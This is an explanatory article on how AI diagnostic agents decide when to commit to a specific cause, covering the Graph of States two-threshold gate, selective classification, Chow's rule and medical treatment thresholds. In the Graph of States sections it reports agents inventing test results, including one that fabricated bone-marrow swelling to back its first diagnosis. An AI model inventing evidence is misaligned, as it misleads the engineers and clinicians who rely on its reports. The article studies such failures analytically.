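# Confidence thresholds for AI diagnostic agents: when to commit to a specific cause, and whether the threshold can set risk tolerance

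## How an AI agent reaches a diagnosis and when it commits

Diagnosis means reasoning from symptoms back to their cause. A doctor does it for a patient with chest pain, and an engineer does it for a server that has stopped saving data. AI agents now attempt both. A diagnostic agent is a program that uses a large language model to reason about a case and to call tools that search a log, run a command on a machine or request a patient's scan. Some work on live systems. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta that has assisted with several thousand incidents.

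An AI diagnostic agent starts from broad possibilities and narrows them as evidence comes in. It seldom gets proof, so it eventually has to commit to an explanation without it. If it commits early, it may name the wrong cause, but if it waits, its answer may come too late or stay too vague to use. Some designs regulate this with a confidence threshold, a minimum score that an explanation must reach before the agent may adopt it. An operator can raise or lower the threshold to try to control risk, but setting it does not guarantee a particular error rate.

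Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes troubleshooting as the hypothetico-deductive method, in which the engineer repeatedly observes the system, proposes possible causes and tests them. AI agents follow much the same cycle. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reason about a failure, call a tool, read the result and use it in the next round of reasoning. Each agent ended with a ranked list of hypotheses, and every hypothesis named a faulty component, a type of fault and the path along which the failure had spread.

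### One incident, from alert to cause

*Graph of States* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026) describes a real incident in which a production machine set off several alerts at once. The agent grouped the alerts, drew up several hypotheses and chose "Filesystem Read-Only" as the most likely, meaning that programs could open files on the disk but not change them. It then checked the state of the filesystem and searched the kernel log, where the operating system records errors. The main filesystem had switched to read-only, and the log contained explicit reports of corrupted metadata, the data that tracks where each file sits on the disk. The agent raised its confidence in the storage explanation, lowered it for the others, moved to a finer level of detail and reported the corrupted metadata as the root cause.

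The table shows an investigation of this kind. The scores and the rival causes are invented. Each entry is a confidence score, meant to express how likely a hypothesis is to be right. The score for "storage problem" is the sum of the scores for the three storage faults next to it.

| Evidence so far | Storage problem | Corrupted metadata | Failing disk | Wrong setting | All other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
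| Alerts only | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Filesystem found read-only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Corruption found in kernel log | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.80. No hypothesis reaches it after the alerts, so the agent must keep looking. Once the agent finds the filesystem in read-only mode, "storage problem" reaches 0.90 and the agent can commit to that branch, which means it stops checking memory and the network and investigates only storage. After the kernel log, "corrupted metadata" reaches 0.85 and the agent can commit to it as the final answer. The rule that allows or blocks these moves is the gate. A gate may apply more than one threshold, as in Graph of States, which also counts pieces of supporting evidence.

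An agent that commits to a branch can still turn back, but often it doesn't. Riddell and colleagues examined the reasoning of six open-weight models, all well behind today's best. When an agent fixated on one hypothesis, or kept a claim that later evidence contradicted, it was at least 45% less likely to find the right cause. This is an association, and a hard case could cause both the fixation and the wrong answer. Other teams have seen the same behaviour. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic system for driverless mining trucks and found in early experiments that a single agent settled too quickly on the first plausible explanation. Doctors call this premature closure, which means committing to a diagnosis before there is enough evidence.

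The agent's scores can also go wrong if it mistakes a failed query for an empty result. If the kernel-log search had timed out, the agent would have seen no reports of corruption and might have lowered its score for corrupted metadata. Diviner guards against this by recording whether each query returned data, returned a valid empty result or failed, and does not count failed queries as evidence for or against a hypothesis.

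### What an agent can do below the threshold

Now let the operator raise the threshold to 0.90. After the kernel log, "corrupted metadata" still stands at 0.85 and the gate blocks it.

The agent can keep investigating, for example by reading the disk's own error counters, which would help distinguish corrupted metadata from a failing disk. Diviner has a step like this, in which a reviewing component compares a proposed conclusion with the recorded evidence and turns each unsupported claim into a concrete question for another check. The number of rounds is limited because checking takes time. Diviner's median investigation already lasts about 15 minutes, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that a correct diagnosis is of little use to responders if it arrives after they have fixed the fault.

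The agent can also give a general answer that names only the category of the cause. "Storage problem" has a confidence of 0.95, which passes the stricter threshold. General answers make up a good part of what these systems deliver. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%, so it helped without naming the cause in at least 15% of them. The truck system produced a timeline of each incident alongside its hypotheses. Two experts judged that the timelines at least narrowed the search to the right area in 8 of 12 incidents, including two where neither expert had accepted any of the top three hypotheses.

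The agent can instead abstain, giving no diagnosis and leaving the case to someone else. One component of the truck system, which searches recent code changes for the cause of a fault, abstains unless it finds evidence that one of them caused it. The work done before abstaining can still be useful. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, suggests keeping a prediction that falls below the threshold as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine.

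### Measuring a gate on 100 cases

Statisticians have long studied the choice between answering and abstaining, which they call selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the central tension the risk-coverage trade-off, in which a system answers fewer cases so that more of its answers are right.

This example uses 100 invented server failures. In each one, the agent has finished its checks and has a leading candidate for the specific cause. It has one score for that cause and another for the broader category the cause belongs to.

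| Cases | Score, specific cause | Specific cause right | Score, category | Category right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 38 | 0.975 | 39 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 24 | 0.90 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. Of the 30 specific causes with a score of 0.80, 24 (80%) are right, and the other rows match too.

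Two measures describe what a gate does with the cases. Coverage is the share of all cases in which the agent commits to an answer, specific or general. Selective accuracy is the share of those committed answers that are right. (Many papers report selective risk instead, which in the simplest case is the share that are wrong.) *MoBayes* (2026), on a system that questions patients and proposes diagnoses, plots the same two measures against each other by moving the threshold for committing through its range. Three gates give these results on the invented cases:

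| Gate | Specific answers (right) | General answers (right) | Abstentions | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.50 | 90 (74) | 0 | 10 | 90% | 82% |
| Threshold 0.90, general answers allowed | 40 (38) | 50 (45) | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Threshold 0.90, specific answers only | 40 (38) | 0 | 60 | 40% | 95% |

If the agent may give general answers, the stricter threshold cuts wrong answers from 16 to 7 without changing coverage, but it also turns 36 correct specific answers into general ones. If the agent may give only specific answers, the same threshold lowers coverage to 40% and leaves 60 cases for people to handle.

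With the 0.50 threshold, 82% of the answers that passed the gate were correct, because most of them scored far above 0.50. Even with perfect calibration, a threshold sets only the minimum expected accuracy of the committed answers, and the actual accuracy depends on the mix of cases.

Without calibration, the threshold also no longer sets a minimum accuracy for specific answers. Suppose the agent is overconfident about the 20 cases in the third row and gives their specific causes 0.95 instead of 0.60. A threshold of 0.90 then lets through 60 specific answers, of which 50 are right. An operator who expected at most one wrong answer in ten gets one in six, and can't detect the problem from the scores alone. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) explains why confidence matters for triage with the example of a hospital model with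 this fault, which could place a life-threatening case behind a routine one with equal confidence in both.

To be useful to a gate, scores must also rank answers well, with right answers tending to score higher than wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. The agent's leading specific cause is right in 77 of the 100 cases. If it gave every one of them a score of 0.77, its calibration would be perfect, yet any threshold would let through all the specific answers or none. Eusebi and colleagues stress that scores can also rank well without being calibrated. Halving every score in the table would ruin the calibration, but a threshold of 0.45 would still pick out the same 40 specific answers as before.

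All of these figures depend on someone judging which answers are right, which is difficult. Two experts assessed the truck system on the same 12 incidents, knowing the repair for each. One accepted one of its top three hypotheses in 9 incidents, and the other did so in 4.

### Two meanings of "precision"

Luo and colleagues describe the effect of stricter thresholds as a "trade-off between precision and conservatism". Precision here means how exactly the diagnosis identifies the cause. Their scoring reflects this, since a diagnosis counts as a "Match" if it identifies the exact cause, while the looser "Relevant" measure also credits a diagnosis in the right area.

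In machine learning, by contrast, precision usually means the share of a system's positive answers that are right. For an agent that may decline to answer, this corresponds to selective accuracy.

Raising the confidence threshold can make an agent's answers less exact but more often right. In the invented example, when the agent may give general answers, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 reduces the number of specific answers from 90 to 40 and increases the share of committed answers that are right from 82% to 92%. Either result could be reported as a change in "precision", which would fall by the first measure and rise by the second, so "exactness" and "selective accuracy" are safer terms.

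Coverage and selective accuracy don't measure how specific a diagnosis is. An agent that answered "something is wrong with this server" in all 100 cases would score 100% on both. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) makes the same point about image classifiers, which can reach perfect accuracy by giving every picture the broadest label available. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) therefore gives correct answers more credit the more specific they are. In its example, a model's sampled answers about Einstein's date of birth agree on 1879 but disagree on the day and month, so giving only the year is better than guessing the full date or not answering.

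### Why both kinds of error matter

A wrong specific answer leads to the wrong repair or treatment. If the agent reports corrupted metadata when the real problem is a failing disk, an engineer may repair the filesystem and leave the disk in service. Ghosh and colleagues consider a plausible but unsupported answer worse than an unresolved case, because it draws the engineer's attention away from the real cause and delays the fix, whereas an unresolved case leaves the engineer investigating.

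An agent that avoids committing to a specific cause can give a correct answer that is too general to help. Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly reports a "Memory Fault" and stops. The actual cause was a memory leak that had exhausted the machine's memory, and the engineers needed to know that to choose the right remedy. How useful a general answer is depends on what the possible causes have in common. Goren and colleagues imagine a brain scan on which a model gives each of three malignant tumour types a score of 0.33. No single type comes near a sensible threshold, but together they give "malignant" a score of 0.99, which is enough to call for immediate action whichever type it is.

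## The two-threshold gate in Graph of States

Graph of States, the system that traced a read-only filesystem to corrupted metadata, moves to a more specific diagnosis only when its leading hypothesis passes two thresholds. One is a minimum lead over the closest rival, and the other is a minimum number of pieces of supporting evidence. Luo and colleagues, who presented the system at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, say operators can tune its risk tolerance by adjusting these thresholds. They ran it with identical settings on medical cases and server failures, so their results also show how one setting affects two very different kinds of case.

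### The graph of symptoms, evidence and hypotheses

The system is a team of language-model agents. A central agent plans the investigation and makes the decisions, and expert agents run the tests. For a patient, the central agent acts as a primary physician and works with a laboratory physician, a pathologist and a radiologist. For a failed server, it acts as an application operator and directs specialists in Linux, networks and databases. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025.

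The agents need a shared record of the investigation's current state. In a short history of the project, Luo and colleagues explain that a shared conversation works badly for this because it keeps growing, which makes it hard for any one agent to identify the team's current beliefs. They instead keep the record as a graph with three kinds of node. Symptom nodes hold the facts available at the start, such as chest pain or an alert, evidence nodes hold test results, and hypothesis nodes hold candidate explanations, each with a confidence score. Arrows connect a symptom to the hypotheses it suggests, a broad hypothesis to its finer versions, and a piece of evidence to the hypotheses it supports or refutes.

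An agent can add evidence only from the output of a tool it ran. Otherwise, it could pass a gate that counts evidence by inventing a test result. When Luo and colleagues inspected errors by hand, they found no invented evidence in Graph of States, against a rate of 22% for the comparison systems.

Each hypothesis also has a level, starting at 1 for the broadest. In the filesystem incident, "Filesystem Read-Only" was at level 1 and the corrupted metadata was at a finer level. The system works on one level at a time. It next investigates the highest-scoring hypothesis at that level, called the "reasoning focus".

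### One round of investigation

The agents work in rounds, and each round has the same five steps:

1. The system finds the current focus.
2. The central agent turns the focus into instructions, and the experts run their tools and analyse the results.
3. The central agent updates the graph. It adds the new evidence and any new hypotheses, draws the arrows, and raises or lowers the scores.
4. The system checks whether the new evidence has undermined a broader hypothesis on which the focus depends. If so, it returns to the earlier level and deletes the finer hypotheses. Luo and colleagues call this backtracking.
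5. The system applies the gate to the leading hypothesis at the current level.

The gate consists of two conditions, and the leader must meet both:

P(h₁) − P(h₂) > δ

E(h₁) ≥ η

P(h₁) is the leader's confidence score, P(h₂) is the runner-up's, and E(h₁) is the number of pieces of evidence that support the leader. The threshold δ (delta) is the minimum lead in confidence, and η (eta) is the minimum number of supporting pieces of evidence.

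If the leader passes, the central agent judges whether it is concrete enough to answer the original question. If so, the agent reports the leader and the investigation ends. Otherwise, the agent splits the leader into finer hypotheses and the system moves down one level. If the leader fails, the system stays at the same level and starts another round.

The same gate thus controls when the agent commits to a branch and when it commits to a final answer. But no threshold controls whether the agent judges an answer "concrete enough". An agent that considers "memory fault" sufficient can stop there as soon as that hypothesis passes the gate, however strict δ and η are.

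### A patient with a suspected spinal infection

Luo and colleagues describe a patient whose symptoms suggested a spinal infection. Suppose that after one round the agent gives "spinal infection" a score of 0.55, "autoimmune vasculitis" (inflamed blood vessels) 0.30 and "tumour" 0.15, and that one blood test supports the infection. These scores and the blood test are invented. The infection leads by 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, so the outcome depends on the settings:

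| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 | Passes | Blocked: too little evidence |
| δ = 0.3 | Blocked: lead too small | Blocked on both counts |

With δ at 0.2 and η at 1, the agent commits to infection as the cause and may spend its second round working out which infection it is. With δ at 0.3, it spends that round checking whether the patient has an infection at all. In the case Luo and colleagues describe, an MRI scan showed no infection, so the stricter setting could have kept the agent from trying to identify one. If the scan had confirmed an infection, the agent would have needed an extra round under the stricter setting.

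A lead of 0.2 is a much weaker requirement than a confidence of 0.80. The infection passes at 0.55, and a leader can pass with less. If the scores at one level add up to 1 and there are n hypotheses, a leader that passes must score more than

(1 + (n − 1)δ) / n

With δ at 0.2, this minimum is 0.60 for two hypotheses, 0.47 for three and 0.28 for ten. So even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the same δ can let through a hypothesis with a 60% chance of being right or one with a 28% chance, depending on how many hypotheses the agent has listed.

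The gate's decision also depends on how the agent words the rival hypotheses. Suppose that, for the same patient, the agent had grouped vasculitis and tumour under "not an infection", with a score of 0.45. Infection would still score 0.55, but its lead would shrink to 0.10, and the gate would block it at δ = 0.2.

The gap rule is good at detecting a close contest. When two hypotheses are at 0.48 and 0.46, the agent should run another test, and the rule stops it from committing to either.

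A common disease can lead by a wide margin before anyone has run a test. Luo and colleagues added the evidence-count requirement, η, so that the agent can't narrow its search on prior probabilities alone. The rule counts only supporting evidence, so a result against the leading diagnosis can lower its score, and therefore its lead, without reducing the count. The count also doesn't measure how much each finding adds, and two findings may repeat the same information.

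### How a blocked gate produces a general answer

Luo and colleagues allowed the agent three rounds, and each expert could retrieve information only three times. An agent that starts at level 1 and passes the gate every time investigates level 2 in the second round and level 3 in the third. If the gate blocks it once, it can investigate no further than level 2. If the gate blocks it in both of the first two rounds, it starts the last round still on level 1.

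When the rounds run out, the central agent writes its report from the current graph. If it has only reached a broad level, it gives a general answer. In the suspected infection case, for example, the agent correctly dropped the infection after the negative scan and turned to autoimmune vasculitis. It then chose the wrong tests to confirm this, used up its budget and reported only a broad category of disease. An agent without the graph, given the same scan, invented swelling in the bone marrow to support its first hypothesis and confidently diagnosed the infection.

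The gate in Graph of States can delay a specific answer, but the agent can't abstain, so its coverage is 100%. The published algorithm also doesn't require the agent to fall back on the last hypothesis that passed the gate. If time runs out while the agent is comparing three kinds of infection, the central agent decides whether to report "infection" or the kind with the highest score.

### Results on patients and servers

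For the medical test, Luo and colleagues used DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from reports in journals such as *The Lancet*. The original benchmark supplies all the test results at the start, but they gave the agent only the patient's complaint and a physical examination, and it had to request every scan or laboratory result. For the server test, they collected 150 real incidents from a company they call only "L", probably Lenovo, where three of them work. The agent received the first alert and had to search logs, read performance data and run a restricted set of commands. Engineers had established the true cause after each incident.

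A language model graded each diagnosis as an exact match, relevant, or neither. Graph of States scored 31.88% on Match and 74.64% on Relevant for patients, and 70.67% and 88.00% for incidents. Relevant includes exact matches, so subtracting Match from Relevant gives the share of diagnoses that were in the right area but not exact. The table shows this share for Graph of States and for the strongest competing method on the medical cases, a team of agents using Forest of Thought, which explores several trees of reasoning at once.

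| Cases and system | Exact | Right area, not exact | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 patients, Graph of States | 44 (32%) | 59 (43%) | 35 (25%) |
| 138 patients, Forest of Thought | 32 (23%) | 55 (40%) | 51 (37%) |
| 150 incidents, Graph of States | 106 (71%) | 26 (17%) | 18 (12%) |
| 150 incidents, Forest of Thought | 42 (28%) | 88 (59%) | 20 (13%) |

On the incidents, the two systems gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but Graph of States more often identified the exact cause rather than just the right area. Luo and colleagues point out that an alert already indicates which part of the system has failed, so most methods find the right area but not the cause. On the patients, Graph of States gave more exact answers and fewer wrong ones. It cost $0.12 per patient, compared with $0.73 for the other system, and $0.10 per incident, compared with $0.94.

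A researcher with clinical experience also graded the medical answers, more generously than the language model did. By the researcher's grades, Graph of States got 55 of the 138 exactly right and 29 wrong, and it still did better than every competing method.

Luo and colleagues took 150 cases from the benchmark and removed 12 whose official diagnosis was mistaken or impossible to derive from the records. In one of these, a man had pneumonia and the official answer was a particular bacterium. The records showed only that it belonged to a broad group of drug-resistant bacteria, and Graph of States gave that group as its answer. Dropping the case is reasonable in a test of exact diagnosis, but a strict gate is most useful for patients like this one, whose records support only a general answer. Results on the remaining cases may therefore understate the gate's value.

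### What removing the parts shows

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and reran the medical cases. Match fell from 31.88% to 19.57% without the reasoning focus, to 12.32% without the graph, and also to 12.32% without the state machine, which handles levels, backtracking and the gate. All three results were below the 21.01% reached by a single agent reasoning in one plain chain. They add in their conference slides that organising the information as structured text helped, but far less than the graph did.

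The loss from removing the state machine amounts to 27 of 138 patients, too many to attribute to chance. Costs also rose from $0.12 to $0.17 per case because the agents had no rule for when to finish and tended to use their whole budget. This design clearly benefits from some control over when to narrow and when to stop, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the gate, since the experiment also removed backtracking and the levels.

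Backtracking can undo a commitment that the gate should have blocked, but it often fails. In the error analysis, failed backtracking was at 30.90% for Graph of States, lower than the 52.78% for the baselines (the systems used for comparison). Luo and colleagues blame a lack of medical knowledge, which may keep the agent from recognising that a decisive result it has retrieved contradicts the current hypothesis.

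The same analysis covers early stopping, in which the agent settles for a superficial diagnosis. The rate was 18.75% for Graph of States and 63.89% for the baselines. Luo and colleagues present these as shares of failed cases, but Graph of States missed the exact answer in 138 cases (94 medical cases and 44 incidents), and no whole number out of 138 gives 18.75%. The two rates do match 54 and 184 out of all 288 cases. Either way, the rate for Graph of States was less than a third of the rate for the baselines.

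On this reading, 17 of the early stops were medical and 37 were in incidents. These counts need some care, because the same reading gives 58 incidents with a wrongly chosen tool, more than the 44 that failed. In the incidents, agents often wasted searches on unhelpful queries and had to conclude before they reached the cause. A looser gate might have let some of them get further in the time they had, though better searches would have helped more.

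Graph of States gave 59 medical diagnoses that were in the right area but not exact, and at most 17 of them could have come from early stopping. Many of the rest may have named a specific disease close to the right one. "Autoimmune disease" and the name of the wrong autoimmune disease can both count as Relevant, though only the second is likely to lead to the wrong treatment.

### Are the thresholds "effective control knobs"?

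When Luo and colleagues varied δ and η on the medical cases, moderate thresholds made the diagnoses more accurate, which they attribute to less hasty reasoning. Very high thresholds raised Relevant and lowered Match, because the agent tended to end with a superficial diagnosis instead of naming a precise cause. They conclude that the thresholds are "effective control knobs" with which users can tune the system's risk tolerance.

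This pattern fits how the gate works. A very loose gate sends the agent down wrong branches, and the agent may not have enough rounds left to recover. A very strict gate uses up the rounds at a broad level even when the leading candidate is right. Exact answers should therefore be most common somewhere in between. Raising the threshold from very low to moderate improves the diagnoses, so even an operator willing to accept more risk has little reason to choose a very low one. The operator gives up exact answers for fewer wrong ones only above the moderate range.

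The size of the effect is uncertain. With 138 patients, a Match score near 32% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points in each direction. Comparisons between settings are somewhat more precise because each setting was tested on the same patients, but a difference of three or four points between neighbouring settings could still easily be due to chance.

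The grading is also noisy. Luo and colleagues had the language model grade ten medical diagnoses five times each, and its grades for four of them were inconsistent. It graded one diagnosis as an exact match twice, relevant twice and wrong once. Across the five rounds, the Match score for the same ten answers was 20% or 30%, and the Relevant score ranged from 60% to 80%. Much of this noise would average out over 138 patients, but a consistent bias would not, and Luo and colleagues found that the model favoured longer answers. If a stricter gate makes the agent write longer reports, with more evidence and more caveats, some of the rise in the Relevant score could come from this bias.

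The main results also suggest that an operator can't expect the same setting to produce the same error rate in every use. Luo and colleagues used one configuration for patients and servers, and the agent misdiagnosed about 25% of the patients and 12% of the server incidents. They varied the thresholds only on the patients, so there is no evidence on whether the best range is the same for servers. The text also doesn't give the default values of δ and η.

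Changing the model could shift the results again, because the central agent assigns the scores itself. If a new model spreads its scores more widely than GPT-5.1, more hypotheses will pass at the same δ, whether or not the new model is better at diagnosis.

Luo and colleagues found that allowing more rounds generally improved the results. An agent that is blocked twice and has only three rounds will probably give a general answer, but with six rounds it might find the evidence it needs to name the cause. Changing the round limit therefore also changes the effect of δ and η.

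## Choosing between a specific answer, a general answer and no answer

Graph of States lets an operator adjust its thresholds but gives no method for choosing them. The right thresholds depend on how much a correct diagnosis helps, how much harm a wrong one does and what happens if the agent gives none. An operator who assigns a numerical value to each of these outcomes can calculate the thresholds.

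### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow described the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. If the leading hypothesis has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is better than abstaining when

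p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold rises to 0.80 when c is 4 and to 0.90 when c is 9. If wrong answers do no harm, the threshold is 0 and the agent should always guess. An operator who picks a threshold of 0.80 is therefore treating a wrong diagnosis as four times as harmful as a right one is helpful, perhaps without realising it.

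Many papers define the rule by the penalty for abstaining. A right answer has a penalty of 0, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, abstaining has some smaller penalty r, and the threshold is 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses r = 0.2 as an example, which gives 0.80 again. This matches the version with c = 4, where abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 5 points less, so r is 1/5.

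The same paper points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. At a threshold of 0.80, the decision is the same for 0.88 and 0.96. An agent can therefore be somewhat overconfident about its surest answers without making worse decisions, as long as its scores are accurate around the threshold.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how abstentions increase with the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 invented server failures, with specific answers only, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 withholds 30 answers scored at 0.80 and 20 scored at 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, 6 of the first group and 8 of the second are wrong, so errors fall by 14, from 16 to 2. An operator could calculate this before anyone had checked a diagnosis, but overconfident scores would make the calculation underestimate the errors.

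### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have a version of the same rule. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm H to one who doesn't. Treating is the better choice on average when the probability of disease is above

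1 / (1 + B/H)

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the benefit is nine times the harm and the threshold is 10%. This is Chow's formula with c equal to H/B, or one ninth.

A sensible threshold can therefore be far below 50%. If a disease is dangerous and its treatment is safe, a doctor may treat for it even when the patient probably has something else. An agent that checks only its leading hypothesis against the threshold will miss this option when the disease worth treating is second or third on its list.

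Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) and derived two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats without more tests above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests first between the two. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as on the benefits and risks of treatment. Chow's payoffs don't include a penalty for gathering more evidence.

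Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues tested whether physicians behave this way by giving 41 participants written cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and acute leukaemia, and varying the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, consistent with the formula. However, a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone, even though the instructions had stated the formula's threshold.

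### Adding a general answer

Chow's rule offers only two choices, to answer or to abstain. To add a general answer, let a right one be worth g, somewhere between 0 and 1, and suppose for now that a wrong answer costs c at either level. If the specific cause has probability s and its category has probability k, the average scores are:

- specific answer: s − c(1 − s)
- general answer: gk − c(1 − k)
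- no answer: 0

The specific answer beats the general one when

s / k > (g + c) / (1 + c)

The ratio s/k is the probability of the specific cause if the category is right. Suppose the agent gives "corrupted metadata" 0.60 and "storage problem" 0.95. The ratio is 0.63, so if the fault is in storage at all, there is a 63% chance that it is corrupted metadata. With g at 0.4, the best choice changes with the cost of an error:

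| Cost of an error, c | Ratio needed | Score, specific answer | Score, general answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Specific |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 | General |
| 4 | 0.88 | −1.00 | 0.18 | General |

The general answer becomes the best choice when c passes about 0.63. Above 7.6, the agent should abstain, because even a 5% chance that the category is wrong outweighs the benefit of a general answer.

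The value of the general answer, g, matters as much as the cost of an error, c. When c is 1, "storage problem" is the better answer if g is 0.4, but not if g is below about 0.26. Of the earlier examples, "malignant" on the brain scan would have a high g and "memory fault" would have a low g.

The general answer also has to beat abstaining, which requires k to be above c/(g + c). With g at 0.4 and c at 4, this threshold is 0.91, compared with 0.80 for a specific answer. The agent must be surer of a general answer because it gains less from one that is right and loses just as much from one that is wrong.

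The table gives the total score on the 100 server failures for each of the three gates used earlier, with the middle gate scored at two values of g.

| Gate | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.50 | 74 | 58 | 10 |
| Threshold 0.90, general answers worth 0.4 | 56 | 49 | 28 |
| Threshold 0.90, general answers worth 0.8 | 74 | 67 | 46 |
| Threshold 0.90, specific answers only | 38 | 36 | 30 |

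If general answers are worth 0.4, the gate that allows them is never the best of the three. The loose gate scores highest when the penalty for errors is low, and abstaining scores highest when it is high. If general answers are worth 0.8, the gate that allows them ties for the highest score when errors carry no penalty and is clearly the best at the other two penalties. Even an operator who knows exactly how harmful errors are can't choose between these gates without knowing how useful the general answers will be.

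### When a wrong specific answer costs more

Suppose the penalty for a wrong specific answer is 4, because it leads to the wrong repair, while the penalty for a wrong general answer stays at 1. If g is 0.4 and the category has a probability of 0.95, the general answer still scores 0.33. The specific answer now scores higher only if its cause has a probability of at least 0.87, up from 0.67 when both penalties were 1.

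Many wrong specific answers are near misses, though. An engineer who hears "corrupted metadata" when a disk is failing at least looks at storage. Let a near miss like this cost d, and let any answer in the wrong category cost c. If the category is wrong, the specific and general answers both cost c, so c drops out of the comparison between them. The specific answer wins when

s / k > (g + d) / (1 + d)

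The penalty for a wrong category therefore affects whether the agent should answer at all, while the penalty for a near miss determines how specific its answer should be. With c at 4 and d at 0.5, the required ratio is 0.60, so "corrupted metadata", at 0.63, is again the better answer. For two related diseases with conflicting treatments, d would be much larger, and the agent should give the general answer unless it is nearly certain which disease the patient has.

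### Climbing a hierarchy

A general answer is at least as likely to be right as a specific answer within the same category. Every case of corrupted metadata is a storage problem, so "storage problem" is right whenever "corrupted metadata" is, and also when the disk is failing. But the general answer leaves out the detail the engineer needs to choose a repair.

An agent can score a specific cause higher than the general category that contains it. For example, a language model that scores each hypothesis separately could give "memory leak" 0.7 and "memory fault" 0.6, which is impossible if both are probabilities, because every memory leak is a memory fault. Hierarchical Selective Classification, the 2024 method for image classifiers, avoids this problem by scoring only the most specific labels and adding their scores to get each category's score. Because errors in the individual scores also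 add up, Goren and colleagues calibrate those scores before adding them.

The "climbing" rule starts at the highest-scoring specific label and moves up one category at a time until a label's score reaches the threshold. In one example, a classifier wrongly labels a picture "Golden Retriever" with a score of 0.29. Any threshold above 0.29 makes the rule climb to a broader label that is correct.

Raising the threshold under this rule can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the rule only moves to broader labels that contain the earlier answer. Goren and colleagues compared it with a rule that picks the most specific label anywhere in the hierarchy that meets the threshold, which has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent gives "failing disk", its only storage hypothesis, 0.40 and three memory faults 0.20 each. At a threshold of 0.35, both rules answer "failing disk". At 0.50, the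 second rule switches to "memory fault", which totals 0.60 but is wrong if the disk is failing. The climbing rule rejects "storage problem", which has only 0.40, and reaches the top of the hierarchy, which amounts to abstaining. In this case, keeping the guarantee means giving up "memory fault", the most probable answer available.

To compare the rules, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how specific an answer is. If a category contains n of the N specific labels, its score is

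1 − log(n) / log(N)

A specific label scores 1 and the top of the hierarchy scores 0. With 1,000 labels, a category of 10 scores 0.67 and a category of 100 scores 0.33. This score is called "coverage" here, but it measures how detailed an answer is, not the share of cases answered. It also doesn't account for how useful the answer is to the person receiving it. "Malignant" and "memory fault" would get the same score if each covered three labels out of the same total.

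For one image classifier, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13% to 4% and left an average specificity of 0.80. Across 1,115 classifiers, climbing improved the overall trade-off between errors and specificity by about 15% compared with plain abstention, and the other rule by about 7%. Average specificity was 0.87 when thresholds were chosen to reach 90% accuracy, but it fell to 0.76 at 95% and 0.40 at 99%.

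### Making only part of an answer less specific

Image classifiers choose from a fixed tree of labels, whereas a diagnostic agent writes a report with many claims in it. In February 2026, the same three researchers adapted the idea to free text. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call the method Selective Abstraction. It works in four stages:

1. The language model writes its answer.
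2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
3. It gives each claim a confidence score. For a claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes.
4. The model puts the chosen versions back together as readable text.

If a diagnostic agent applied a confidence threshold to each claim separately, it could name the faulty component but describe the fault only in general terms, as "out of memory". A single threshold on the whole answer would pass or block both claims together.

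To measure how much information remains, the researchers estimated how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. "Born in London" applies to about 20,000 of the 12 million people in the Wikidata database and scores 0.39, while "born in England" applies to about 135,000 and scores 0.28.

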